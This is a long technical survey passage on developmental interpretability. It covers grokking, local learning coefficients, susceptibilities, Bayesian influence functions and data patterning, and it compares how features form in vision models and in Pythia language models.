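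Test accuracy can make structure seem to form more suddenly than it does. Researchers have built *progress measures*, which track a network's progress towards its eventual solution. Barak and colleagues built one for the task of deciding whether a selected set of bits contains an odd number of ones. They found that SGD gradually strengthens a useful part of the gradient while the loss is still level. Nanda and colleagues worked out the procedure that a transformer learns for modular addition and based their measures on its parts. Hoogland and colleagues note that such measures can reveal changes that are invisible in the loss, but only if researchers already understand the solution. Measuring the LLC doesn't require that knowledge, though researchers still have to work out what a change in it means.

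An ordinary MNIST classifier doesn't grok. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) made a three-layer classifier grok by cutting the training set from 60,000 digits to 1,000 and multiplying all the initial weights by a constant greater than 1. The network quickly fitted the 1,000 digits, and its test accuracy improved much later. *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022) had earlier used the same two changes.

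In their explanation, good solutions lie at a moderate overall weight size, w_c, while solutions that only fit the training data exist at any larger size. A network that starts with large weights finds one of those first. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, then brings it slowly towards w_c. If the weights start at size w₀ and weight decay has strength γ, this takes about

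t ≈ ln(w₀/w_c) / γ

steps. For weights that start eight times too large and γ = 0.001, that is about 2,080 steps, and halving the weight decay doubles it. In a small artificial task, the delay did vary in inverse proportion to weight decay, while the time needed to fit the training data stayed the same.

Later results suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. *A rationale from frequency perspective for grokking in training neural network* (2024) reports grokking on MNIST with large initial weights and no explicit weight decay. Liu and colleagues themselves saw it without weight decay in a network that predicts a property of molecules, and suggested that something else in training had the same effect as weight decay. *Deep Grokking* (2024) compares two networks of the same depth trained on different amounts of data. They generalised differently, but the overall size of their weights followed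 almost the same path, with no sign of a transition.

The frequency paper also reports no grokking at the default weight size, but those runs used a different optimiser and step size as well, so its comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the initial weights. Liu and colleagues' experiments are better evidence for the same conclusion.

Liu and colleagues also explain why the effect is weaker on images. On MNIST, a poor internal representation still allows about 95% accuracy, and a good one raises this towards 100%. In modular addition, accuracy with a poor representation is no better than chance. An image classifier therefore usually has less to gain from a late change of method. The MNIST experiments show that image networks can generalise late, but they needed a sixtieth of the usual data and enlarged weights, so they are weak evidence about how features form in an ordinary training run.

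### How graphs can create jumps and hide them

In their simplest experiment, Liu and colleagues asked a network to predict numbers instead of classes. To imitate accuracy, they counted an answer as correct if its error was below 0.01. A threshold like this can make steady progress look like a sudden jump. If every test error starts between 0.9 and 1.1 and shrinks by 0.1% per step, the smallest will fall below the threshold at about step 4,500 and the largest at about step 4,700. Accuracy will rise from 0% to 100% in those 200 steps, even though the errors shrink at the same rate throughout training.

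Classification accuracy has a threshold too, since only the top-scoring class counts. Accuracy over thousands of images is usually smoother than in this example because the images cross the threshold at different times. But a small group of very similar images may all cross it together. A researcher could detect this from the loss on those images.

The time axis can have a similar effect. Suppose accuracy rises in a straight line from 10% to 90% over 10,000 steps. On a logarithmic axis from 1 to 10,000, the first three-quarters of the graph ends at step 1,000, when accuracy has risen by only 8 points. The other 72 points fall in the last quarter, so the steady rise looks sudden. Researchers often use logarithmic axes for grokking because the delay can be many times longer than the initial fitting. This is reasonable, but a sharp bend on such a graph should be called sudden only if it also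 appears on a linear axis.

The stage boundaries that Hoogland and colleagues found depend partly on their use of a logarithmic time scale. They smoothed the LLC curve and looked for places where its slope against the logarithm of training time was close to zero. This slope equals the ordinary slope multiplied by the number of steps so far, so a slow rise is more likely to count as flat early in training than late. Only perfectly flat points are unaffected by the choice of scale. Repeating the analysis on an ordinary time scale would show which boundaries remain.

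Averages can also hide real steps. A linear network might have modes of strength 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, each starting at 0.1% of its full strength. The tenth mode takes about 22 units of time to rise from 10% to 90%, but the eleventh reaches its halfway point only about 3.5 units after the tenth. When the tenth is half learned, the eighth to the fourteenth are all between 10% and 90%. Each follows the same kind of S-shaped curve as before, but once the network has learned the first few modes, the combined error falls smoothly. A smooth loss curve is therefore compatible with many separate steps inside the network or none at all, and researchers have to measure the parts separately to find out which.

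### What the dispute over "phase transitions" is about

Critics of the 2023 agenda object that researchers call almost any S-shaped curve a phase transition. In physics the term has a stricter meaning, such as a change in which state has the lowest free energy. A sudden drop in the loss may mean only that several parts had to be in place before any of them was useful. An attention head needs four matrices to work together, and induction needs heads in two layers, so this dependence could explain why induction heads appear suddenly, without any Bayesian theory.

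Daniel Murfet and his coauthors on the toy-model paper reply by distinguishing two kinds of transition. In a *dynamical* transition, a training run stays near one critical point of the loss, where the gradient is zero, and later moves to another. A *Bayesian* transition, the strict kind, is a jump of the posterior as the number of examples grows. They accept that either kind can occur without the other, and give the missing change from pentagon to hexagon as an example. They propose that a Bayesian transition usually underlies a dynamical one, and call this the *Bayesian antecedent hypothesis*. Their analysis of the toy model supports the hypothesis for all but two of the transitions they list, and is inconclusive for those two.

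The critics' explanation fits the dynamical definition well. In the two-weight network, a = b = 0 is a critical point, and a run that starts nearby leaves it slowly. Researchers still disagree about whether Bayesian theory adds anything to this account beyond toy networks.

The falling LLC in the regression transformer suggests that structure doesn't always form in sudden stages. In a Bayesian transition, the new solution must be more accurate but also more complex. The regression model kept improving while its LLC fell, so its later solution was both more accurate and simpler. Ignoring the smaller terms in the free energy, a Bayesian learner would prefer that solution with any amount of data, so its preference would never change. Hoogland and colleagues say that existing theories don't account for these stages.

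The term that Timaeus now prefers, "developmental stage", suits most of the published examples better, since it promises neither speed nor a Bayesian explanation.

### The four ways the agenda could fail

According to *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, transitions might be too rare, too frequent, too large or too isolated to be useful for organising interpretability.

Sudden stages would be too rare to be useful if structures such as induction heads formed suddenly but almost everything else formed gradually. This seems the most likely problem for image classifiers trained with labels. Grokking requires unusual settings, Chen and Bonner found that many components of a ResNet-50 develop gradually, and nobody has published a test of whether curve detectors appear suddenly. The evidence is limited, though, because few researchers have followed a known visual circuit at closely spaced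 checkpoints.

If a self-supervised network learns an embedding of several hundred dimensions a few directions at a time, it may instead go through a hundred or more overlapping steps, and listing them would not simplify much. Theory predicts that linear networks learn the strongest modes first, so researchers could begin with those. But a mode's strength measures how much of the data it explains, and a rare behaviour that matters for safety could depend on a very weak mode.

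The evidence on how much of the network each change involves is mixed. The language model's induction circuit is small, with two previous-token heads in the first layer and two induction heads in the second. In the regression model, the collapse affected a large share of the weights that produce the output, then spread to earlier layers. The agenda's outlook on this problem was fairly optimistic, partly because networks can work well after most of their weights are removed. However, pruning shows only that a finished network can be small, and a change during training could still involve many of the weights that pruning would later remove.

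If transitions were isolated, listing them would not explain the finished network. The language model is encouraging because the order of its stages helps explain how its circuit works. It learned to use word position before its previous-token heads formed, and those heads supply what the induction heads need. In the exact theory of linear networks, modes grow independently, so knowing when one appeared doesn't help predict what the next will do. Researchers could test for a similar dependence in image classifiers by delaying the edge detectors and checking whether the curve detectors also appear later.

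## Can a change be traced to parts of the network and to training data?

A researcher who wants to delay a network's edge detectors needs to know which weights contain them and which photographs help them form. The LLC of a whole network doesn't identify either. If it falls at step 2,000, the change could be in the first layer or the last, and images of frogs or of trucks could have caused it. Researchers at Timaeus and their collaborators have adapted the LLC's sampler to help locate such changes and identify the data behind them. Most of their tests use language models, but two use image classifiers.

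### One component or one kind of data at a time

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, introduced two refined versions of the LLC. The *weight-refined* LLC describes one component C, such as a layer or an attention head (a part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the text). The sampler disturbs only that component's weights and keeps all the others fixed:

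λ̂_C = nβ(average loss with only C disturbed − loss at the checkpoint)

The *data-refined* LLC uses the same formula with a different kind of data, such as computer code instead of general text. For an image classifier, it could use only photographs of frogs. A researcher can also measure a single component on a single kind of data.

The LLCs of a network's components need not add up to the LLC of the whole network. For example, a network with loss (ab − 1)² has an LLC of 1/2 at a = b = 1. With b fixed at 1, the loss is (a − 1)², so a has an LLC of 1/2, and by symmetry so does b. These sum to 1 rather than 1/2 because fixing one weight prevents it from compensating for changes in the other.

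The data-refined version also assumes that the checkpoint is a local minimum for the new data. This is doubtful because a network trained on a mixture of text and code could probably improve on code by getting worse at text. The sampler may then find weights with a lower loss on code, which makes the estimate too low.

Wang and colleagues measured the sixteen heads of the two-layer language model whose stages Hoogland and colleagues had described. The heads' curves were similar at first and then separated. A clustering program grouped the curves by shape, and the groups matched the heads' roles, which the researchers had identified independently by checking what each head attended to and what went wrong without it. For example, previous-token heads fell into one group and induction heads into another, though these groups are very small because the network has only two heads of each of these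 types. The whole curves separated the roles more reliably than the values at the end of training would have.

The induction heads had low values even though they are very important to the model, so a refined LLC doesn't measure a component's importance. In the second layer, the heads with the highest values had memorised the most *multigrams*, which are common sequences of three or four tokens, sometimes with gaps between them. A long list of phrases takes more information to store than a rule for copying.

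The two induction heads had nearly the same value on general text, but one had a much higher value on code. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head had specialised in code-like patterns. They then switched off each head and looked at the passages where the model's predictions worsened most. For the head with the higher value on code, these passages contained more punctuation and special characters, as predicted.

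### Finding the multigram circuit

Wang and colleagues also used the refined LLC to find a circuit that nobody had described before. They suspected that the two layers learn to cooperate on complex multigrams, and that this displaces simpler ones. To test this, they needed data with only simple multigrams, so they used text generated by a one-layer transformer, which can't learn complex ones.

Early in training, the heads had similar values on the simple text and on ordinary text. The curves separated at around the time the previous-token heads formed, and the values on the simple text then fell relative to those on ordinary text. The multigram heads in the first layer had some of the largest relative falls, which was surprising because switching them off harmed the prediction of multigrams throughout training. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads had stopped completing simple phrases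 themselves and had begun to pass information to the second layer.

The researchers checked this with bracket matching. One second-layer head helps to predict closing brackets, and switching it off raised the loss sharply. They then left that head on but replaced what it received from the first-layer multigram heads with average activations. The loss rose for nested brackets, and this effect began at about the time in training that the LLC curves had suggested. The same change made little difference for unnested brackets by the end of training.

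This is the best evidence that the refined LLC can lead to a new finding. Researchers used the measurement to decide where and when to look, then confirmed part of the explanation with an intervention. Finding out what the change was still took a good deal of ordinary interpretability work.

### How a component responds to a change in the data

A refined LLC shows how precisely a component's weights have to be set for a certain kind of data, but not what would happen if the training data changed. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed a measure of the effect of such a change. They call it a *susceptibility*, after the physics term for a material's response to something such as a magnetic field.

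Suppose a researcher adds a small proportion h of frog photographs to the training data. If L is the loss on the original data and L′ is the loss on frogs, the loss on the mixture is

L_h = L + h(L′ − L)

Let φ_C be the rise in the original loss when only component C is disturbed. The susceptibility is the rate at which the average of φ_C changes as h increases from zero, divided by nβ. The sampler visits weights with a probability proportional to e^(−nβL_h), and differentiating this gives a simple result:

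χ_C = −Cov(φ_C, L′ − L)

Cov is the covariance over weights sampled with the original data, so the researcher can estimate the response without adding frog images or training another network.

For example, suppose three disturbed versions of a layer raise the overall loss by 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, and that the loss on frogs exceeds the overall loss by 0.02, 0.05 and 0.08. The covariance is 0.0002, so the susceptibility is −0.0002. Damage to this layer raises the loss on frogs more than the loss on other classes. Adding frog images to the training data would make such damage raise the overall loss more, so a Bayesian learner would keep the layer closer to weights that work well.

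Baker and colleagues used the same small language model to calculate a susceptibility for each attention head and each of many thousands of tokens in context. To compare tokens, they subtracted each head's average susceptibility. A negative result suggests that the head helps predict the token, which they call expression, while a positive result suggests that it works against the token, which they call suppression.

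They then used principal component analysis to look for heads that respond alike. The first component accounted for 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second, and all the heads responded in much the same way. The second component separated the five heads of the known induction circuit from the other eleven in all four networks they trained with different seeds. If each head's sign on this component were random, a perfect split in both layers would happen about once in 16,000 times, so chance is an unlikely explanation even though the researchers looked at several components.

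This agrees with earlier work that had identified the circuit by other methods. But the second component accounted for only 1.8% of the variance in one layer and 0.4% in the other. The third component was less clear, because only three of the five heads it picked out were known to match brackets, and the researchers were unsure why a fourth was included.

### The "embryology" of a language model

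Baker and colleagues mainly studied finished networks. A follow-up from the same group, *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), calculated susceptibilities throughout training. The responses to patterns such as repeated phrases were small at first, then grew quickly as the model developed, according to a summary in *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026).

The follow-up also mapped the tokens. Each token has sixteen susceptibilities, one for each head, and a program called UMAP places tokens with similar values close together. Wang and Murfet describe the resulting shape as getting fatter as the induction circuit formed and growing a "fin" of spaces, ordered by how many other spaces came before them. The fattening corresponds to a measurable rise in the variance of the second component. The other findings from the maps rest mainly on visualisation, and UMAP can distort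 distances.

Wang and Murfet tested the fin by changing the training data. When they shortened every run of spaces to a single space and trained a new network, the fin lost its shape. They then replaced about half of the closing curly brackets in the data with runs of up to 50 brackets, and a network trained on this data had a new fin made of brackets. However, they drew the second map from the modified text, which contains many runs of brackets absent from the original. The new fin could therefore partly reflect the new text rather than a change in the network. Mapping the original network on the modified text would separate these two explanations.

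### The influence of one image on another

If φ is the loss on a single example instead of the loss of a component, the same mathematics shows how training examples affect one another. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, define the influence of training example i on example j as

BIF(i, j) = −Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ)

where ℓᵢ and ℓⱼ are the losses on the two examples over the sampled weights. If the losses on two frog photographs rise and fall together, the influence is negative, which means that giving one photograph more weight in training should lower the loss on the other.

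The classical formula for influence requires the inverse of the Hessian. If a network has flat directions, its Hessian has some zero eigenvalues and therefore no inverse. The usual remedy is to add a small constant to the eigenvalues and approximate the Hessian one layer at a time. Kreer and colleagues used EK-FAC, a leading method of this kind, as their main comparison.

Their first experiment with images used Inception-v1 on ImageNet. For a few test photographs, they displayed the training photographs that each method ranked as most influential. The two methods often ranked similar images highest, and sometimes the same ones. For a terrier, the top images from both methods were other terriers. This comparison is only visual, and ranking the training photographs by similarity alone might work as well.

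The second experiment is much more informative because it compared predictions with real training runs. Kreer and colleagues used a ResNet-9 with about 2 million weights, taken from Jordan's work on fast training. They calculated the influence of CIFAR-10 training images on a fixed set of test images, then retrained the network on many random subsets of the training images. For each subset, they used the influence scores to predict the loss on every test image. They scored these predictions by their correlation with the retrained networks' actual losses. They repeated the whole procedure five times with different seeds.

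The Bayesian method did about as well as EK-FAC. It was slightly better when the set of training images was small and slightly worse when it was large, though the second difference was within the margin of error. Both methods clearly beat TRAK and GradSim. EK-FAC was about five times faster on this network, so it would be the better choice for a finished small classifier. But on the largest Pythia models tested, the Bayesian method was about a hundred times faster for a small number of queries. It was less accurate than EK-FAC when the researchers fine-tuned a Pythia model with 14 million weights, which they attribute to problems with sampling.

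The CIFAR-10 test is valuable because few of these methods have been tested so directly. Fast training made it practical. But the test concerns the losses of finished networks, so it doesn't show which images helped a particular feature form, or when they helped.

### Influence that changes sign

A training example may help a network at one point in training and harm it at another. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied this in the linear network that Saxe and colleagues had used to model how facts about living things are learned. The network first learns to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats.

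While the network was learning to separate animals from plants, the dog example helped it learn about sparrows and made it worse on pines. Once the network began to separate mammals from birds, the dog example made it worse on sparrows too. The influence between a mammal and a bird was strongest around when the network began to represent them differently.

Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in three ways. They estimated the Bayesian influence at successive checkpoints, derived the influence mathematically, and retrained the network without the dog example. They also removed examples for short periods of training, and the loss changed most when the removed example's estimated influence was at its peak. This is strong evidence about when an example matters, although the network is linear and its dataset is tiny.

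They explain the peaks with singular learning theory. Suppose a Bayesian learner is moving from one region of weight space to another, and the second region has a share π of the probability. The covariance between two losses then includes the extra term

π(1 − π) Δᵢ Δⱼ

where Δᵢ and Δⱼ are the differences in average loss between the regions. If the new region lowers one loss by 1 and the other by 0.8, this term is 0.2 when the regions are equally probable, but only 0.008 when π is 1%. Influence should therefore peak in the middle of a phase transition, most of all for the examples on which the two regions disagree.

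However, this argument requires a sampler that visits both regions, and the sampler in these experiments is pulled back toward one checkpoint. The derivation for the linear network also produced the peaks without any jump between regions. The experiments show that influence changes during training, but they are weak evidence that Bayesian phase transitions cause the changes.

In the Pythia models, Lee and colleagues averaged the influence between types of token. Opening and closing brackets had a helpful influence on each other very early in training, then the opposite influence as the model learned to tell them apart. The influence among repeated phrases strengthened from about step 128, peaked near step 30,000 and then weakened. The researchers connect this pattern to the induction circuit, but other evidence suggests that Pythia's induction heads form between about steps 1,000 and 5,000,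 so the change at step 128 may have a simpler cause.

In a small language model trained from scratch, giving repeated phrases more weight just as the induction circuit began to form sped up its formation much more than doing so earlier. The nearest equivalent for images is Achille and colleagues' experiment with blurred photographs, which also did more damage at some times in training than at others. A researcher could combine the two approaches by estimating which images matter at each stage of a CIFAR-10 run, then removing those images for a few epochs at a time.

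### The cost compared with ablation and retraining

*Ablation* is a simpler way to study a component. The researcher replaces its output with zero, or with its average, and measures how much the loss rises. Ablating 20 components of a CIFAR-10 classifier one at a time and testing each version on 10,000 images would take 200,000 image passes. Estimating a refined LLC for each component with the ResNet-18 settings of Lau and colleagues would take about 123 million image passes, and sampling also requires gradients. Susceptibilities require a similar amount of computation to refined LLCs, because Baker and colleagues' method draws separate samples for every component.

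Ablation can put a network into a state that never occurs in normal use, and other components may compensate for the missing one. The sampler makes smaller changes, which should be more realistic. But Baker and colleagues found almost no correlation, token by token, between susceptibilities and the damage from ablation. They take this to mean that susceptibilities contain new information. It could also mean that susceptibilities are a poor measure of what a component does for a particular token. The susceptibilities agree with the known induction circuit, which supports Baker and colleagues' reading for that circuit, but other cases need to be tested separately.

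For small image models, the computation needed to estimate influence should also be compared with that needed for retraining. Estimating the influence of all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images at one checkpoint from 1,000 sampled sets of weights takes 50 million image passes, not counting the sampler's own steps. That is about as much computation as 34 of Jordan's fastest training runs. A researcher who already suspects the blurred photographs could use the same computation to train 17 networks with them and 17 without. Influence estimates make more sense when there are thousands of images and the researcher has no particular ones in mind. The researcher could then retrain without the images that rank highest.

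### Hundreds of patterns in a small Pythia model

Gordon and colleagues calculated susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context, using the Pythia model with 14 million weights. A clustering program found 510 groups of tokens to which the attention heads responded similarly. For example, it separated asterisks used for multiplication from asterisks used to format text, and put "will", "must" and "should" in one group.

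The researchers compared these groups with features that SAEs had found in a Pythia model five times as large. About half of the groups (259 of 510) had a matching feature. The comparison is independent, but some matches are easy to get. Many groups contain a single token, such as a comma in a list of email addresses, and any feature that responds mainly to commas could match several of them. The match rate for groups defined only by their token would be a useful baseline.

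In models with up to 1.4 billion weights, tokens from the same group still tended to have similar susceptibilities, while random sets of tokens did not. But when the researchers searched the larger models from scratch, they found only 241 to 358 groups in each. They suggest several reasons, including that sampling is harder in larger networks. They didn't change the training data, so they can't show that the patterns in the data caused the groups.

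### Choosing data to change which structure forms

Wang and Murfet did change the data. Susceptibilities predict how a network's components respond to a change in its training data, and *patterning* reverses the calculation. If χ is the table of susceptibilities, a small change dh in the data should change the components by dμ = χ dh. To produce a desired change, the researcher uses

dh = χ⁺ dμ

where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which gives the smallest change in the data that comes closest to the desired effect.

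Wang and Murfet first applied this to the induction circuit in the small language model that Baker and colleagues had studied. The second principal component picks out the tokens most closely linked to the circuit. They multiplied the loss on these tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four networks with each weight. With a weight of 0, induction heads almost completely failed to form. With 2 or 4, they formed earlier and worked better. Networks with a weight of 1 usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three.

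The researchers measured induction by how strongly the heads attended to earlier copies of a phrase, so the result doesn't depend on susceptibilities being accurate. As a side effect, the weight of 0 also changed the network's response to numbers and parts of words. It is not very surprising that a network fails to learn induction when it gets no benefit from predicting repeated phrases. A simple search can find such phrases, so the experiment would be stronger evidence for patterning if it had included a comparison with weights chosen by that search.

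Their second experiment is a harder test, in which a transformer has to decide whether a sequence of brackets is correctly nested. The training data leave out sequences such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order. A network can get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by comparing the number of opening and closing brackets. Testing it on the missing sequences shows which rule it has learned, since the nesting rule scores near 1 and the counting rule near 0.

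Both rules have the same loss, so a Bayesian learner should prefer the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find training sequences that should raise the LLC of one rule more than the other. They added similar sequences to the training data and trained 100 networks on each version.

| Sequences added | Intended effect | Measured effect on the LLC | Average test score |
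|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.310 |
| "Almost nested" | Make nesting more complex | Rose for nesting, hardly changed for counting | 0.004 |
| "Almost equal" | Make counting more complex | Fell for both, but further for nesting | 0.497 |

The "almost nested" sequences worked as planned, and all 100 networks learned to count. The "almost equal" sequences also moved the networks in the intended direction, but they made nesting simpler when they were supposed to make counting more complex. Wang and Murfet think the change in the data may have been too large for a theory of very small changes. The effect was also weaker. If the runs were independent, the rise from 0.310 to 0.497 would be at least 2.7 standard errors, but the 100 runs combined ten seeds with ten data orders, so the evidence is less certain.

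Even so, the researchers changed how many networks learned each rule without adding any examples on which the rules disagree. Similarly, an image classifier could learn to recognise cars by their wheels or by the tarmac if every car in its training data is on a road. A researcher could try to favour wheels by reweighting the existing photographs, then test the networks on cars in fields. Small classifiers need so little compute that the researcher could train hundreds for each weighting and still run a comparison in which a person chooses the photographs by eye.

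## Do results from small vision models hold for language models?

A researcher could use patterning to make a small classifier recognise cars by their wheels. Whether the result would help someone who trains language models depends on what they want to transfer: a measuring method, a general law of training, or a particular feature or timetable.

Methods are the easiest to carry over from small vision models to language models. The LLC's sampler needs only a loss and its gradient, so it can run on almost any network, though researchers may have to find new settings and check its accuracy again. A general law, such as that networks learn simple statistics before complex ones, carries over only if it also predicts correctly how language models behave. Particular features and timetables are the least likely to carry over. A text model has no obvious use for a curve detector, and knowing that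 one forms at step 1,000 in a vision model doesn't help to predict when an induction head will form in a language model.

Some laws are also more specific than others. Networks probably change fastest early in training whatever the data, but this doesn't help a developer much. A rule for how much sooner a network learns a pattern when that pattern's weight is doubled would be far more useful, but also more likely to fail on text.

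### How the two kinds of training differ

Jordan's baseline trains a network on every CIFAR-10 photograph 45 times, while a language model typically sees most of its text about once. Repetition lets a network memorise individual examples, which lowers its training loss below its test loss. In a single pass, nearly every batch is new, so the two losses stay close together. Grokking in its usual form requires a gap between them, and Toneva and colleagues' forgetting counts require repeated examples. The losses also level off differently. A classifier that has fitted all its images reaches a loss near zero, and its growing confidence can then change measures such as the Fisher information. A language model's loss levels off well above zero because the next word in a text is rarely certain. It is therefore especially doubtful that findings from late in a classifier's training hold for language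 models.

The labels matter as well. A CIFAR-10 label carries at most 3.3 bits of information (log₂ 10) per image. A choice among 50,000 tokens can carry up to 15.6 bits, and a language model makes one at every position. A classifier can discard whatever doesn't help to separate its classes. *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (2026) compares image models layer by layer and reports that classifiers, unlike the other models, discard information about low-level image statistics in their final layers. If colour becomes harder to read from a classifier's last layers during training, the labels may be the reason. CIFAR-10 also has the same number of images in each class, while some words are far more common than others. Uneven frequencies spread learning out over time, which can hide separate steps in the average loss.

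Convolutional layers are built to detect local patterns, while a transformer has to learn which positions to combine. An induction head can look up a position by its content, which an ordinary convolutional layer can't do. In 2021, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues reported striking differences between convolutional networks and vision transformers. According to Järve and colleagues' summary of that work, transformers have more uniform representations across layers and use information from the whole image in earlier layers. A finding about which layer a feature forms in may therefore not carry over even between image networks. Studying vision transformers removes most of the architectural difference from language models, although image patches can usually all exchange information, while a language model can only use earlier text.

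Image researchers also crop, mirror and recolour their photographs during training, which teaches the network to ignore position, direction and colour. Kuntala and colleagues found that this affects which features develop. Language models usually train on unaltered text, so a researcher should at least repeat the runs without these alterations before claiming that a feature's timing follows from a general law.

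### Long-lived features in Pythia

*Features have life history. And we should care*, by Philipp Stecher and three colleagues, is the nearest language-model equivalent to the study of feature migration in ViT-Tiny. They trained SAEs on four layers of Pythia models with 160 million and 410 million weights, at step 0 and six later checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 143,000. They linked features at neighbouring checkpoints if their activations on the same 20,000 tokens correlated at 0.5 or higher. They used the term *carriers* for features that lasted for at least four of the six trained checkpoints. The smaller model had 51 carriers and the larger had 49.

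Most carriers formed early. At step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, 37 of the 51 and 29 of the 49 were already present. The smaller model's loss was still above 5 then, compared with about 2.9 at the end. About a third of the carriers were weakly active before training began.

However, the definition favours early features. A feature that forms after step 40,000 can appear at no more than three checkpoints, so it can't count as a carrier. When the researchers required a feature to be present at all six checkpoints, every carrier had formed by step 1,000. They take this as evidence that the threshold doesn't matter, but the result follows from the requirement, because a feature present at all six checkpoints must be present at the first.

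They also report that features formed and died about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards. Two separately trained SAEs never match perfectly, so comparing checkpoints produces some false births. If every comparison produced the same number, the rate per step would fall by up to 40 times just because the gaps between checkpoints grow from 1,000 steps to 40,000. The counts still support an early burst when they aren't divided by the number of steps. In the smaller model, births weighted by the number of tokens that activate each new feature fell from 1.29 million in the first 1,000 steps to 154,000 in the next 9,000.

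To test whether each model relies on its carriers, the team replaced all the carriers' activations with averages. The loss rose by 0.90 in the smaller model and 0.52 in the larger. Removing a similar number of broad features that had not lasted raised it by 0.57 and 0.14. The difference is clear in the larger model, but in the smaller one the margins of error overlap.

In the smaller model, removing the 19 carriers with no clear meaning raised the loss by 0.91, though with a very wide margin of error, while removing the 32 that people could interpret raised it by only 0.001. Many of the 19 respond to broken characters and other fragments of text encoding, so the features this model depends on most seem to deal with how software splits text into tokens. An image classifier doesn't process text, so it would not have these particular features, even if models in general turn out to form early,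 long-lasting ones.

The researchers could partly predict which features would last. A simple statistical model that used only how features behaved at step 1,000 ranked a future carrier above another feature about 80% of the time. But of the 37 features it ranked highest, only four became carriers. Picking at random would have found fewer than one, so the method could narrow the search for carriers but not reliably identify them.

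### Small language models settle later than large ones

A prediction can fail when model size changes, even if the data and architecture stay the same. In *Tending Towards Stability*, Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024) studied five Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, using CKA to compare each layer's output at successive checkpoints with its output at the end of training.

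After 20% of training, the largest model's attention layers had an average similarity of 0.7 to their final state, and its other layers had an average of 0.8. The two smallest models were at about 0.5 and approached their final state less steadily. Earlier layers settled first in models of every size. The large models got close to their final state sooner because more of their later layers also settled early.

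Larger models also used a greater share of their available dimensions. The team measured this with the *effective rank* of a weight matrix:

exp(−Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ)

Here pₖ is the share of the matrix's total strength in direction k. If four directions have equal shares, the effective rank is 4. If one has 97% and the others 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2. In the later layers of small models, the effective rank tended to fall during training. Attention layers with a higher rank generally settled sooner, but Diehl Martinez and colleagues note that this is only a correlation.

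Part of the gap may arise because larger models learn more from each step, and all five models trained for the same number of steps. Mao and colleagues saw such a difference in learning speed between large and small ResNets. Comparing the Pythia models at equal loss instead of equal steps would test this explanation. However, learning speed alone wouldn't explain why the small models settled less steadily.

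Small language models tend to get worse late in training. Earlier research linked this to a mismatch between network width and vocabulary size, since a small Pythia model has to turn fewer than a thousand numbers into scores for about 50,000 tokens. A CIFAR-10 classifier needs only ten scores, so it shouldn't have this problem, and large language models have much less of it. In this respect, a small classifier might be a better guide to large language models than a small language model is, but nobody seems to have tested that.

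The study of long-lived features found another change that depends on model size. In the last layer of the 160-million-weight model, the number of active features fell from 612 to 39 between steps 80,000 and 120,000, while the loss kept improving. The last layer that the team studied in the 410-million-weight model showed no such collapse. A researcher with only the smaller model could easily have taken the collapse for a normal stage of development.

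### What image networks and Pythia have in common

In *Scaffolded representation learning in deep networks*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) report that image networks formed features in the same order across 55 training runs. Features shared by many classes came first, followed by features for groups of related classes and then features for single classes. The team trained ResNet-18, ViT-Small and a hybrid of convolution and attention on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, according to the paper's Nature Portfolio *Machine Learning Checklist V 1.1*. When they corrupted the boundaries between groups of classes, the networks had more trouble learning the finer distinctions, which makes it more likely that the later features depend on the earlier ones. Because the result holds for three designs, it is less likely to be peculiar to convolution.

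The researchers had to change the method for Pythia. In the image networks, they used class labels to measure how specific each feature was. Text has no such labels, so they called a feature broad if the tokens that activated it included most of those that activated many other features. This is a different property, because a feature for animals and a feature for the ends of lines could both be broad, but only the one for animals is a coarse category that a network could later divide into dogs and cats. The researchers say only that the carriers are a candidate explanation for the order seen in images.

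| | Image networks | Pythia models |
|---|---|---|
| When features change most | Early in training | Early, mostly in the first 1% |
| Where long-lived features are | Mostly in early layers (ViT-Tiny) | Mostly in early layers (160 million weights) |
| Which features come first | Those shared by many classes | Many of the broad features that last |
| Which layers settle first | Deeper layers (ViT-Tiny) | Earlier layers |

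The agreement about long-lived features is the most promising because it has a plausible explanation. In the smaller Pythia model, the four layers studied had 29, 16, 6 and 0 carriers, from earliest to latest. Järve and colleagues also found that features from the early layers of ViT-Tiny lasted longest. They connect this to an explanation proposed in earlier work on the language model BERT, that residual connections carry an early feature forward through the network, so there is no reason for it to disappear. If that is right, the pattern should appear in any transformer.

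The two studies may not actually disagree about which layers settle first. Järve and colleagues measured whether features stayed near the same layer, while Diehl Martinez and colleagues used CKA to measure how similar a layer's whole output was to its final state. A layer could keep the same features while their relative strengths changed, which would lower CKA. Applying both measures to both vision and language models would show whether the results conflict.

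Some findings about where features occur in the network change from one set of images to another, so they are unlikely to hold for text. On ImageNet, movement towards the input was most common among features from ViT-Tiny's early layers, but on Mixed 10 it was most common among those from later layers. The least class-specific features were in the upper layers on ImageNet and the lower layers on Mixed 10, though Järve and colleagues suspect that the limited size of their SAEs caused this second difference.

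### The same measure on images and text

Researchers have applied a few measures to both vision and language models, including measures based on sharpness (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues), simple statistics (Belrose and colleagues) and Bayesian influence (Kreer and colleagues). The broad patterns appeared in both, but some details and the best choice of method differed.

These are fairly weak tests of transfer, because nobody used the image results to predict the language results in advance. Stronger tests may be scarce for historical reasons. Barez and colleagues write that researchers often treated work on language networks and vision networks as separate, although the questions were related and the techniques sometimes similar.

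### The dispute over relevance

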